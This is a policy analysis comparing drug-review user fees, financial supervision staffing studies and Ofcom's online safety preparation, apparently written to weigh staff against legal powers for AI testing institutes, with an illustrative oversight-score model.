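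The FDA found errors in the data used by Carpenter and his colleagues. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had also "missed a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

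These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings greatly affect the ratio between the groups. The correction reduced it from nearly five to three, which is still a large difference.

The 2012 paper extended the analysis to account for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the final stage of a review, when officials settle a drug's label and decide how to explain its risks, suffered most.

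Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result too in *Time Enough for Safety*. Using a corrected data set and additional explanatory factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time constraints and later safety problems. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had replied to the 2008 article.

The link between the deadline and later safety problems could arise even if reviewers didn't rush. A drug with an awkward safety question takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline and more likely to cause trouble later. The FDA had an interest in rejecting Carpenter's finding, and Carpenter had an interest in defending it. There are too few serious cases to rule out either result, so the deadline's effect on safety is not well established, although its effect on timing is.

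GAO's auditors had the same difficulty with small numbers. They found that a higher percentage of drugs had left the market for safety reasons since the Act, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. The FDA replied that the increase appeared only in one four-year period, according to BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002).

AI institutes already work to short deadlines, such as the 30-day window in the American order of June 2026. If AI testers behave like drug reviewers, they will reach many of their conclusions in the last few days, when there is little time to discuss how to word a warning. A law could let the regulator extend the review, without losing funding, when a test raises a specific concern. The extension would need its own limit, or the regulator could use it to block a model indefinitely.

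### Dependence on the companies that pay

By 2008 fees from drug companies covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Critics worry that an agency funded this way will treat the companies as customers. This danger affects the whole budget, unlike the regulatory capture that can arise when staff hope to work for industry later.

A single company has little influence over the FDA, because its fee pays for a review whatever the outcome. The industry as a whole has more, because Congress must renew the programme every five years and considers how well the FDA has met its deadlines. When a renewal is late, the FDA risks losing its authority to collect fees. According to BIO (2026), a lobby group for biotechnology companies, officials in past cycles prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the expiry date approached. Some reviewers might leave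 before Congress acts. The present programme runs to the end of fiscal 2027, so the FDA could soon face these risks again.

BIO wants the renewal, so it has reason to stress the danger. But its point also supports the critics, because an industry that could let the FDA's funding lapse has a strong position when it negotiates the next deadlines.

Wolfe (2014), a longstanding critic at the campaign group Public Citizen, concluded that the programme probably had affected drug approvals. He thought the influence came partly from the changes in law and attitude that accompanied each renewal, not only from the money. This fits the evidence from 2003 fairly well. If the source of funding has little effect on speed once staff numbers are accounted for, any industry influence is more likely to come from the conditions attached to the funding.

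*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested whether favouritism explained large companies' faster approvals, using 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Large companies had an advantage mainly because the FDA was familiar with companies that had applied often and preferred the first drugs to treat a disease. An AI regulator could develop a similar habit without any improper influence. It would find OpenAI's tenth model easier to review than a new developer's first, so the new developer would wait longer.

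The fees also affected FDA work that they did not pay for. GAO reported that a smaller share of the agency's funds was available for other activities, and that the programme had increased reviewers' workload and departures and reduced their training. Congress later widened what the fees could cover, and the third version of the Act included money to double the number of staff who monitor drugs already on sale, to 200.

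### Fees for testing AI models

The draft Great American AI Act would also let CAISSI charge user fees. The FDA's experience supports the idea that when a regulator has too few people to do useful work, company fees can pay for more capacity just as taxpayer money can.

The fees sped up the FDA's reviews but did not give it the power to refuse approval, which it had held for more than fifty years before it began charging. Companies were paying to shorten a wait that the law imposed on them. A developer in Britain or the United States can release a model without anyone's approval, so it has no such wait to shorten, and a fee would feel like a tax. Developers would have more reason to support fees under a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, because an understaffed regulator would then delay their products.

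Drug reviews are also more standardised. Companies run the clinical trials, and the FDA's reviewers examine the results using methods they have applied to hundreds of earlier drugs. A new reviewer can use these established methods, whereas a new tester at AISI may spend months helping to build a test. The figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff is therefore almost useless for estimating how much an AI institute would be likely to gain from more staff.

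A regulator funded by fees also depends more on each company when fewer companies pay. The FDA approved an average of 41 new drugs a year between 2010 and 2018, and its fees were spread across many more applications and products. There are only about five frontier AI developers. If they split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, a fifth of the regulator's income. The regulator might hesitate to order a withdrawal that could ruin one of them, because it would lose the fees that paid for 20 of its 100 staff.

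*Certified Safe* regards the small number of models as an advantage for approval, since the regulator would have fewer to examine. But it would also make funding harder, because a few developers would have to pay all the fees.

A well-designed fee can reduce this pressure. Revenue from a charge for each test would fall when developers submitted fewer models, and the charge might tempt companies to present a new model as a minor update. An annual charge based on a developer's size would be steadier, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, already raises money from the industries it oversees. The law could also require payment for a full year after a company withdraws a model, so that the regulator would not immediately lose staff because of a strict decision.

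American drug fees have two features worth copying. The FDA adjusts the total it collects each year for the expected workload, and it can add to that total to maintain a reserve. An AI regulator with the same formula could collect more when developers planned more releases, without waiting for Congress to act. If it held a reserve equal to half a year's spending, it could keep its testers even if renewal came late. The reserve would be particularly useful under the draft Great American AI Act, which would expire after three years, because the first dispute over renewal would come sooner than it does for drugs.

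Fees should probably not be the only source of income. A regulator funded only by fees might neglect work that no developer wants to pay for, such as testing a foreign open-weight model or studying how models cheat on evaluations. Congress could fund that work from taxes and use developers' fees to cover the cost of reviewing their own models. The regulator would then have some staff whose jobs did not depend on those fees.

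## Financial supervision: staff and resources compared with formal powers

Financial supervision allows a better comparison of staff and legal powers than the FDA does. The FDA could already refuse a drug when companies began paying for more reviewers, so its history can't show which matters more. Financial regulators' powers and budgets differ widely between countries, and in one American case a supervisor lost most of its staff while the law stayed the same.

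### Powers and budgets across countries

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked lawyers in 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares to the public. From the answers they built an index of public enforcement that runs from 0 to 1 and averages five scores:

- the regulator's independence and focus on securities markets
- its power to make rules
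- its power to demand documents and testimony
- its power to order companies, share distributors and accountants to stop or correct something
- criminal penalties for misleading investors

La Porta and colleagues compared the index with seven measures of how well developed each country's stock market was. Stronger powers were associated with a higher total market value and more new share issues, but not with the other five measures. No single power mattered consistently, and investigative powers were associated only with a larger number of listed companies. They concluded that public enforcement "plays a modest role at best", and that laws requiring disclosure and helping investors to sue did more. However, the index was more closely associated with market development in richer countries, perhaps because their governments were better able to use their powers.

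Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, thought the index measured the wrong thing, because many regulators have powers they never use. They replaced it with the regulator's staff per million people and its budget per $1 billion of GDP. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. Canada had nearly 39 securities staff per million people, and Spain had just over eight.

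Regulators' formal powers often did not match their resources. France scored 0.77 on the index of formal powers, against an average of 0.52, but its regulator's budget relative to GDP was about a third of the average. Japan scored zero on all five parts of the index, though its officials regulate largely through informal discussion and guidance, which the index doesn't count.

The result changed when Jackson and Roe repeated the earlier tests using the new measures, with resources and formal powers side by side. Resources had a statistically significant link to the size of the stock market in seven of eight tests, and formal powers in only one. In further tests with newer data, resources did about as well as disclosure rules and better than rules on investors' lawsuits.

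The score of seven to one makes the link look more solid than it is. When Jackson and Roe used methods that limit the influence of extreme values, resources remained significant in 50% or 71% of tests, depending on the method. One extreme value was Nigeria's reported budget, which was four times the American one relative to GDP. Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. Resources also did not predict how efficient or stable a market was.

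The comparison was also somewhat biased against legal powers, which are harder to measure than staff. Jackson and Roe found that the two leading indices of formal powers were slightly negatively correlated (-0.11), although both were supposed to measure the strength of public enforcement. A badly measured factor tends to look unimportant even when it matters, so staff and budgets may have seemed more important partly because they are easier to count.

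### Which causes which

A large stock market may lead to a well-funded regulator, because investors with money at stake demand protection. One reader of Jackson and Roe's paper compared securities regulators to motor vehicle offices, which hire more clerks when more drivers pay fees, although hiring clerks doesn't cause more driving. Jackson and Roe replied that people might well drive less if cars had no number plates and other drivers had no licences or insurance. They also noted that Congress cut the SEC's funding during the 1990s boom and raised it after the Enron scandal, so budgets don't simply rise with the market. They thought that market size and regulators' funding probably affect each other.

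The size of their estimate suggests that budgets can't explain the whole link. An extra $108,600 in the regulator's budget per $1 billion of GDP was associated with a near doubling of the stock market from its average of about 80% of GDP. In a $1 trillion economy, that would mean an extra $109 million a year for the regulator and nearly $800 billion in extra market value. Good regulation may be an excellent investment, but it is unlikely to produce a gain that large by itself. Countries with well-funded regulators probably differ in other ways that also help their markets.

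Howell Jackson later accepted that comparisons across many countries are a poor way to establish cause. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he and Jeffery Zhang argued that newer research with better data showed that enforcement affects markets. Jackson has an interest in that conclusion, but stronger evidence than his own supports it, including a study of a regulator that moved to another city.

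### A supervisor that lost its staff

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly for homes. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats the move as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one factor for some groups but not others. The 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gives the detailed figures.

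The official reason for moving the bank from Arkansas to Texas was that Dallas had better transport links. Texas had been asking for the move since the 1950s, and Arkansas no longer had enough influence in Congress to prevent it. These reasons were unrelated to how risky the district's thrifts were. The bank moved quickly and offered modest relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief.

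Only two of the 11 who stayed were field supervisors. They had almost 500 thrifts to watch, about 250 each, across 550,000 square miles. Later in the crisis that followed, three thrifts counted as the normal maximum for one supervisor. The shortage lasted about two years, partly because the Reagan administration was cutting federal staff.

Kandrac and Schlusche studied federally chartered thrifts. The law governing these thrifts did not change, and their capital requirements and lending limits were the same in every district.

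Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the ninth district and held steady nationally. The count of examinations misses much of the damage, partly because most of the later ones lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days. It also doesn't measure the work lost when supervisors resigned. They had judged whether loans were sound and pressed a thrift's directors to correct problems. The examiners, who checked the books, worked for a federal office, and fewer of them left.

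To estimate the effect on risk, Kandrac and Schlusche compared changes over time:

effect of losing supervisors = change in the ninth district − change in other districts

This removes any pre-existing difference between the districts and any change that affected the whole country. It works only if the two groups' risky investments would have moved in parallel without the relocation, as they did in the year before it.

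The measure of risk was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property, land development and construction, and subsidiaries doing business that the thrift could not do itself. Congress had recently given thrifts much more freedom to make these investments, and most managers had little experience with them. After the move, the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, allowing for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. Thrifts' capital, which absorbs losses, averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so losing half the value of those extra investments would have wiped out the average thrift's capital.

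Ninth-district thrifts also grew 15-21% faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items that inflated it. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts.

The obvious alternative explanation is falling oil prices, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, with thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. The Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. Texas thrifts did not differ from others in the ninth district. Commercial banks in the same places could make the same kinds of loans but had different supervisors, and they showed no increase in risk-taking. This last test is particularly persuasive because local economic conditions would have affected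 the banks too.

At the beginning of 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the ninth district for six weeks. Risky investments there stopped growing faster than elsewhere when the visiting staff arrived, although they had no previous knowledge of the thrifts. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

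This is encouraging evidence for secondments, although the borrowed staff already did the same job elsewhere and could use powers that the district had never lost.

### The cost of the failures

Thrifts across the country failed in large numbers in the late 1980s. Outside the ninth district, thrifts with more of the risky investments were more likely to fail. Kandrac and Schlusche applied that relationship to the extra risk in the ninth district and estimated that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures. At the district's average cost per failure, these would have cost $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

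They describe part of this calculation as naive. The calculation combines several estimates, so the $5.4 billion figure is much less certain than the rise in risky lending.

The shortage also made failures more expensive. Failed thrifts in the ninth district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier. Their losses had grown while they stayed open, when a supervisor with more time might have closed them. After adjusting for other differences, the cost of a failure as a share of the thrift's assets was about 30 percentage points higher in the ninth district.

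Divided among the 37 people who were missing for two years, $5.4 billion is about $73 million per person per year. That would justify almost any salary, but it is an average for a team that nearly disappeared, and one more supervisor beyond those 37 would have been worth far less.

### Banks that received more attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016, revised 2019), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied a smaller difference in supervision. The US Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts whose boundaries date from the 1910s. In 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore rank near the top in St Louis but much lower in New York.

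Supervisors in each district spend at least twice as many hours on roughly the five largest banks as those banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues used data from 1991 to 2014 to match each of these banks with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

The top-ranked banks had about 25% fewer bad loans, and their profitability varied 40% less. The difference was greatest when the industry was in trouble. By the study's estimate, a 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9-10% less volatile earnings, which protected a bank against default as much as an extra 1.5-2 percentage points of capital. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, so closer supervision did not appear to hold them back.

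Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that leading local banks had steadier profits partly because their customers were loyal. The difference in bad loans was only weakly significant. They also had to leave out the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. This omission matters for AI because a regulator mainly has to oversee a few developers that have no close equivalents.

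### Diminishing returns

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) estimates how much the value of supervisory hours differs between banks. Supervisors spend more time on banks already in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause the trouble. The paper therefore uses differences in hours that were not caused by a bank's own condition, such as when a bank receives less attention because other banks in its district need more.

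In the 2021 version of the paper, Eisenbach and colleagues report that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means that the bank fails or its supervisors give it a failing rating.

The same numbers show why returns diminish. Suppose a bank receives 100 hours. Doubling that takes another 100 hours and lowers the risk to 3.0%. Doubling it again takes 200 hours, and even if that removed the whole remaining risk, it would save only 1.5 points per 100 hours. A more realistic assumption is that every doubling reduces the risk by the same proportion, about 43%:

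| Supervisory hours | Chance of severe stress | Reduction per 100 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3% | |
| 200 | 3.0% | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 1.7% | 0.65 points |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.18 points |

On this assumption, an hour in the third doubling achieves less than a tenth as much as an hour in the first. Only the first step comes from the study, and the rest is extrapolation. The ninth district in 1984 was above the first row of the table. It had too few supervisors to visit most thrifts, so each additional supervisor would have been very valuable.

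Jackson and Roe also found diminishing returns in some of their cross-country tests, but the effect was very small. More resources were still associated with larger markets across almost all of the range they observed.

The benefit of extra supervisory hours also depends on which banks receive them. At the riskiest banks, doubling the hours lowers the chance of severe stress by 8 points instead of 2.3. These banks already receive more than three times as many hours as the safest, so doubling their hours takes more additional hours, and the advantage per added hour is proportionally smaller. Even so, Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors gave risky banks less time than they would have if their only aim had been to minimise the number of banks in distress.

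Supervising a bank that is 10% larger takes only about 6% more resources for the same quality of supervision. If AI companies were similar, overseeing one large developer would take fewer people than overseeing two developers half its size, though nobody has measured this.

After the financial crisis of 2007-2009, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50% and shifted attention to the largest banks. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. This may still have been sensible, because the failure of a large bank does far more harm. An AI regulator that assigned all its new testers to the leading developers would face the same trade-off between leading and smaller developers.

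The Federal Reserve also added staff too gradually to keep up with the growth in risk. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if it had already had its 2014 resources in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath.

### Staff with powers and staff without them

Kandrac and Schlusche provide the best evidence that supervisory staff affect what companies do, because the staff left for reasons unrelated to the thrifts. Hirtle and colleagues and Eisenbach and colleagues support the finding with less extreme differences. All but one of the people who wrote these three studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. But Kandrac and Schlusche's ninth-district study concerns a different supervisor, and its comparison with commercial banks would be hard to attribute to bias.

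These three studies measure the effect of staffing when supervisors already have formal powers. Thrifts had to meet capital requirements, file financial reports and accept examinations. The two remaining supervisors had the same authority as a full team but too little time to use most of it. The EU AI Office has a milder version of that problem, with extensive powers and 71 people in its enforcement units, so the evidence supports giving it more staff.

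The evidence is much less informative about AISI, which has many testers and no powers. Kandrac and Schlusche studied a supervisor that lost its staff but kept its powers. Judging how much AISI loses by having no powers would require a case where a supervisor lost only its powers.

Bank supervision suggests that legal powers make supervisors' work much more effective. Most of the Federal Reserve's instructions are confidential and fairly informal. Supervisors describe a weakness and set a timetable for fixing it, and a bank that ignores them risks a public order, a fine or limits on its growth. The thrifts' supervisors also preferred negotiated agreements, but officials in Washington could order a thrift to stop a practice. Private requests were therefore effective partly because formal action could follow, whereas AISI's private reports are not backed by any such threat.

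Bank supervisors can also spend extra hours on any bank they choose, even if it objects, whereas AISI depends on the developer's consent. Jackson and Roe argued that a well-staffed agency with limited powers to punish can still use those powers well. That is plausible, and AISI's record gives it some support, but they offered it as part of their reasoning for measuring resources and did not test it.

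Evidence on new powers with resources held constant is much harder to find. The nearest example is Dharmapala and Khanna's 2008 study of India, which Jackson and Roe describe briefly. It compared two groups of similar companies, one of which became subject to tougher corporate governance rules, with serious public penalties for breaking them. Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, rose significantly more in the group under the new rules.

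Both groups were in India, so a general improvement in Indian regulation would not easily explain the difference. But Jackson and Roe don't say whether the regulator's resources stayed the same, and the regulator could have moved staff towards the companies under the new rules. The rules and penalties also applied to the same group, so their effects are hard to separate. The study therefore suggests that new legal obligations with penalties can be valuable, but it doesn't show what powers add when staff and money stay the same.

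The AI Act may allow a similar comparison, because older models generally don't have to comply until August 2027. Until then, researchers could compare what a company discloses about its older and newer models, since the AI Office's staff would be the same for both. They would have to account for newer models usually being more capable and attracting more questions anyway.

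## Which measure to take first, with a worked example

A government that wants both more staff and new legal powers usually has to start with one of them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, started with staff. It began preparing to regulate online safety in 2020, three years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act and more than four years before Ofcom could enforce the Act's first duties. The Act makes social media companies, search engines and pornography sites responsible for limiting illegal content and protecting children.

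### Ofcom hired before it had powers

In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that it would need almost 350 extra people for the new job, an increase of more than a third on its staff of about 960. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) gives the staff numbers and costs up to March 2023. The later budgets come from Ofcom's *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), and the latest headcount comes from *Internet* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament.

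| Financial year | Online safety staff | Cost or budget | Stage of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 34 | £2.7m | Government confirms Ofcom as the regulator |
| 2021-22 | 152 | £14.7m | Bill enters Parliament, March 2022 |
| 2022-23 | 346 | £38.2m | Parliament debates the bill |
| 2023-24 | more than 450 planned | £47.0m | Act passed, October 2023 |
| 2024-25 | more than 450 planned | £66.0m | First duties enforceable, March 2025 |
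| 2025-26 | about 550 | £72.6m | First full year of enforcement |

These headcounts depend on who counts as online safety staff. *Ofcom* (Clark, 2025), another ministerial answer, gives only 189 posts for 2023-24 because it counts the Online Safety Group and leaves out the lawyers, researchers and enforcement staff who worked on online safety in other groups.

Ofcom paid for the early years from radio spectrum licence fees that it would otherwise have handed to the Treasury. Online companies were originally due to start paying in 2024-25, but delays to the bill pushed this back. The technology secretary confirmed 2026-27 as the first charging year in a letter, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (Kendall, 2025). Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026, after more than 40 companies had notified it (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*, 2025).

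Only companies with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue pay the fee, and those with less than £10 million of it from Britain are exempt. Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) reports an expected rate of 0.02-0.03% of that revenue, so a company at the threshold would owe £50,000-75,000 a year. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom does not profit from imposing them.

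### What enforcement followed

In its first year of enforcement, Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines. The ten most popular pornography sites introduced age checks, as did X, Telegram, Discord and Reddit. Snapchat improved its assessment of illegal content after Ofcom's enforcement team intervened. Most of these companies changed their conduct without paying a fine, presumably because they knew Ofcom could impose one.

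In May 2026, X also promised to review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and to assess 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's report, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). By October, X had sent its first quarterly report on this work, Ofcom (2026) announced.

The fines have brought in very little. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Many of the others are small overseas sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can't ask a court to restrict a site merely because it has not paid, and Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this.

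A fine can work even if it isn't paid. One pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. But the Lords committee opened its inquiry partly over concerns that the whole regime is ineffective, according to Research Live's *Lords committee opens investigation into Online Safety Act*.

### What early hiring gained

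Ofcom took about 32 months, from July 2020 to March 2023, to assemble its first 346 people. If it had waited for the Act to pass in October 2023 and then hired at the same pace, it would have reached that number in June 2026, 15 months after the first duties became enforceable. It might have hired faster once the law was finished, so the time saved by starting early could be less than a year. A late start would also have delayed the powers, because Ofcom had to write more than 40 codes, guidance documents and other papers, and it could not enforce companies' duties until the relevant ones were ready.

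The preparation had cost about £56 million by March 2023, seven months before the bill became law. Ministers kept changing the bill, so some of that work could easily have been wasted. Ofcom limited the risk by starting its research with illegal content and child protection, which stayed in the bill when the government altered the duties on legal but harmful material for adults. The National Audit Office judged that Ofcom had made a good start, but also reported Ofcom's concern that further delays could make recruits lose interest or leave.

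Ofcom was also lucky in its timing. *Online safety role leads to Ofcom hiring frenzy* (Bicheno, 2024), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Ofcom recruited from large technology companies while they were cutting jobs. AI institutes, by contrast, have to hire evaluators from companies that are still competing to employ them.

Nobody can say exactly how much Ofcom achieved by hiring early, because there is no equivalent regulator that hired late. The EU AI Office offers a rough comparison. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into an online suicide forum in April 2025, about a month after it gained its first powers. Four months after the AI Office gained its own powers, it had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. But the suicide forum was an easier target than OpenAI, and even that case took until May 2026 to end in a fine of £950,000. Ofcom's investigation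 of X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok began in January 2026 and was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed its scope, according to Digital Policy Alert.

On balance, Ofcom's early hiring probably helped. It made sense because the government had already committed to a law and named Ofcom as the regulator. AISI has no such commitment to rely on, but hiring early is also less risky for it because its engineers can test models whether or not a law is passed. Most of Ofcom's new staff would have had little to do if Parliament had dropped the online safety bill.

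### A simple model of oversight

The choice between staff and powers is easier to examine with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI institute. The model multiplies three shares:

effective oversight = share of frontier models tested × share of tests with adequate access × share of serious findings that companies act on

Suppose that 100 frontier models each have one serious fault, and that any test with adequate access finds it. An institute tests 40 of the models. It gets adequate access in half of those tests, so it finds 20 faults, and companies fix 30% of them, or six. Its score is 0.06:

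0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

A body without legal powers still scores above zero because companies voluntarily give some access and fix some faults. In the Longterm Wiki's formula, it would score zero. Money isn't a separate share, so it counts only when it raises one of the three shares.

The institute in the example has staff but no legal powers, roughly like AISI. Doubling its staff would let it test 80 models instead of 40. With legal powers instead of more staff, it would still test 40, but the example assumes that the rate of adequate access would rise to 90% and the rate of action on findings to 80%.

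| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Double the staff | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Add powers | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Do both | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.576 |

In this example, legal powers help more than twice as much as doubling the staff. Hiring alone could not match them, because even an institute that tested every frontier model would score only 0.15. It would have poor access in half of its tests, and companies would ignore most of what it found.

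The order changes for a body that already has powers but few staff, like the EU AI Office. Suppose that it tests 10% of models:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072

Tripling the institute's staff raises the product of the shares to 0.216. Further legal powers would add much less. Raising the access and compliance shares to 0.95 and 0.85 gives 0.081, and even perfect access and compliance would give only 0.1.

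The two bodies start with similar scores, 0.06 and 0.072, but need opposite measures. A single index of regulatory capacity would rate them about equal and wouldn't show which measure each one needs.

### When staff should come first after all

The case for legal powers depends on what the law contains. A law that guarantees access but can't make companies act on findings would give the first institute a score of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108. That is slightly worse than doubling the staff, though better than increasing them by half, which gives 0.09. A law that only made companies act on findings would give 0.16, so in this example the power to require a fix raises the score more than the power to demand access to a model.

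Legal powers also create work, because someone has to draft rules, answer companies' lawyers and prepare evidence for court. If this takes a third of the testers' time, the score with powers falls from 0.288 to 0.192, still well above the 0.12 for doubling the staff. Doubling the staff would become the better choice only if legal work took more than 58% of the testers' time.

An institute can avoid most of that loss by hiring other people for the legal work. Ofcom's online safety budget comes to about £132,000 per person, so 50 such staff would cost around £6.6 million a year, a tenth of AISI's budget. Ofcom also set aside money for litigation and unforeseen online safety costs in 2025-26 but did not need it. Litigation against a company with OpenAI's resources might use up that reserve quickly.

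Companies may cooperate less once a law compels them. Suppose they hand over only what the law lists, so adequate access falls from 50% to 40%, while the threat of fines raises action on findings to 60%. The score is 0.096, and doubling the staff is better. The two measures tie if legal powers raise adequate access only to 60% and action on findings only to 50%.

Ofcom's experience gives some reason to expect better than that. Large platforms introduced age checks and made commitments, and the worst refusals came from small sites. CADE's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act* reports Ofcom's argument that private pressure on companies sometimes produces faster changes than formal investigations alone. Ofcom has an interest in saying so while critics complain about its enforcement, but the changes at Snapchat fit it. But checking a platform's age controls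 requires much less goodwill from the company than testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

Faster model releases alone do not change the order of the measures. If companies release twice as many models and the institute can test no more than before, the tested share halves and so does every score in the first table. But hiring then has more room to help. An institute with five times the staff could test every model and score 0.15, just above the 0.144 that legal powers would give it, though few governments would pay for that many people.

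| Assumption | Double the staff | Add powers | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.12 | 0.288 | Powers |
| Law covers access only | 0.12 | 0.108 | Staff |
| Legal work takes a third of testing time | 0.12 | 0.192 | Powers |
| Legal work takes two thirds of testing time | 0.12 | 0.096 | Staff |
| Companies give only what the law lists | 0.12 | 0.096 | Staff |
| Companies release twice as many models | 0.06 | 0.144 | Powers |

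The second body's ranking is harder to reverse, but its powers may be weaker than they look. If a court decided that the AI Act does not cover models still in the lab, the AI Office's adequate access might fall from 90% to 40% and its score to 0.032. Amending the law would then bring the score back to 0.072, compared with 0.064 from doubling the staff and 0.096 from tripling it.

The model leaves out some advantages of hiring. A larger team might produce more convincing evidence. If companies then acted on 40% of findings instead of 30%, doubling the staff would give a score of 0.16. The model also leaves out the diminishing returns that researchers found in bank supervision, which would lower the score for a large expansion. It assumes that companies forced to share their AI models would fix faults as readily as other companies, but the most reluctant would probably resist fixing them too.

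### Hiring while Parliament debates

Hiring takes one to three years, and a law can take longer. The Online Safety Act took three years from the bill's introduction to the first enforceable duties. The next table assumes that doubling the first institute's staff takes two years, that gaining legal powers takes three, and that neither brings any benefit until it is complete.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
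|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Powers only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.151 |
| Hire while the law is passing | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.278 |

Over the first three years, hiring staff is the better choice because the law has not yet taken effect. Over five years, powers are better if they arrive within about four years. A government that started hiring only when the law took effect would do no better over the five years than one with "powers only", because its recruits would only become useful at the end of the fifth. Nearly half of the five-year benefit comes from having the staff ready, which is the strongest argument for Ofcom's approach.

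The law might also never pass. On the same assumptions, staff add 0.18 over the five years, and powers add 0.456 if the law passes. Hiring therefore has the higher expected value if the law's chance of passing is below about 39%. A minister with a parliamentary majority can raise that chance, but the director of an institute mostly can't and would be sensible to keep recruiting.

### An order for each kind of body

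For a body like AISI, legislation should come first, and the bill should cover action on serious findings as well as access. Meanwhile, the body should keep recruiting, including some of the lawyers and investigators it would need to use the new powers. Waiting to hire until the bill passes would cause a delay that Ofcom avoided.

A body like the AI Office should fill its posts first. Staff seconded from public bodies can do some of the testing before the 2027 recruits arrive, and outside evaluators can run tests that the office's own staff have no time to build. The office also needs an early answer on the research exemption to know whether its access is closer to 90% or 40%.

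CAISSI has little of either, so the order is less obvious. With the first institute's access and influence but only a tenth of models tested, it would score 0.015. Legal powers would raise the score to 0.072, and tripling the staff would raise it to 0.045. But a small team would have as much legal work as a large one. If CAISSI had only 12 technical staff, as its budget suggests, and legal work occupied six of them, half of the testing would stop. The score with powers would then be only 0.036, lower than from tripling the staff. Six people would be 6% of AISI's technical team. CAISSI should therefore expand first, or Congress should pay for the legal staff in the same law that creates the powers.

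University partnerships come later in all three cases, because they add little to any of the three shares in the short term.

### Indicators that an expansion is working

A government can track most of the model's shares with records that an institute should be keeping anyway.

| Indicator | What to record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Days of access before release | Days from receiving a model to its launch, and the form of access | Adequate access |
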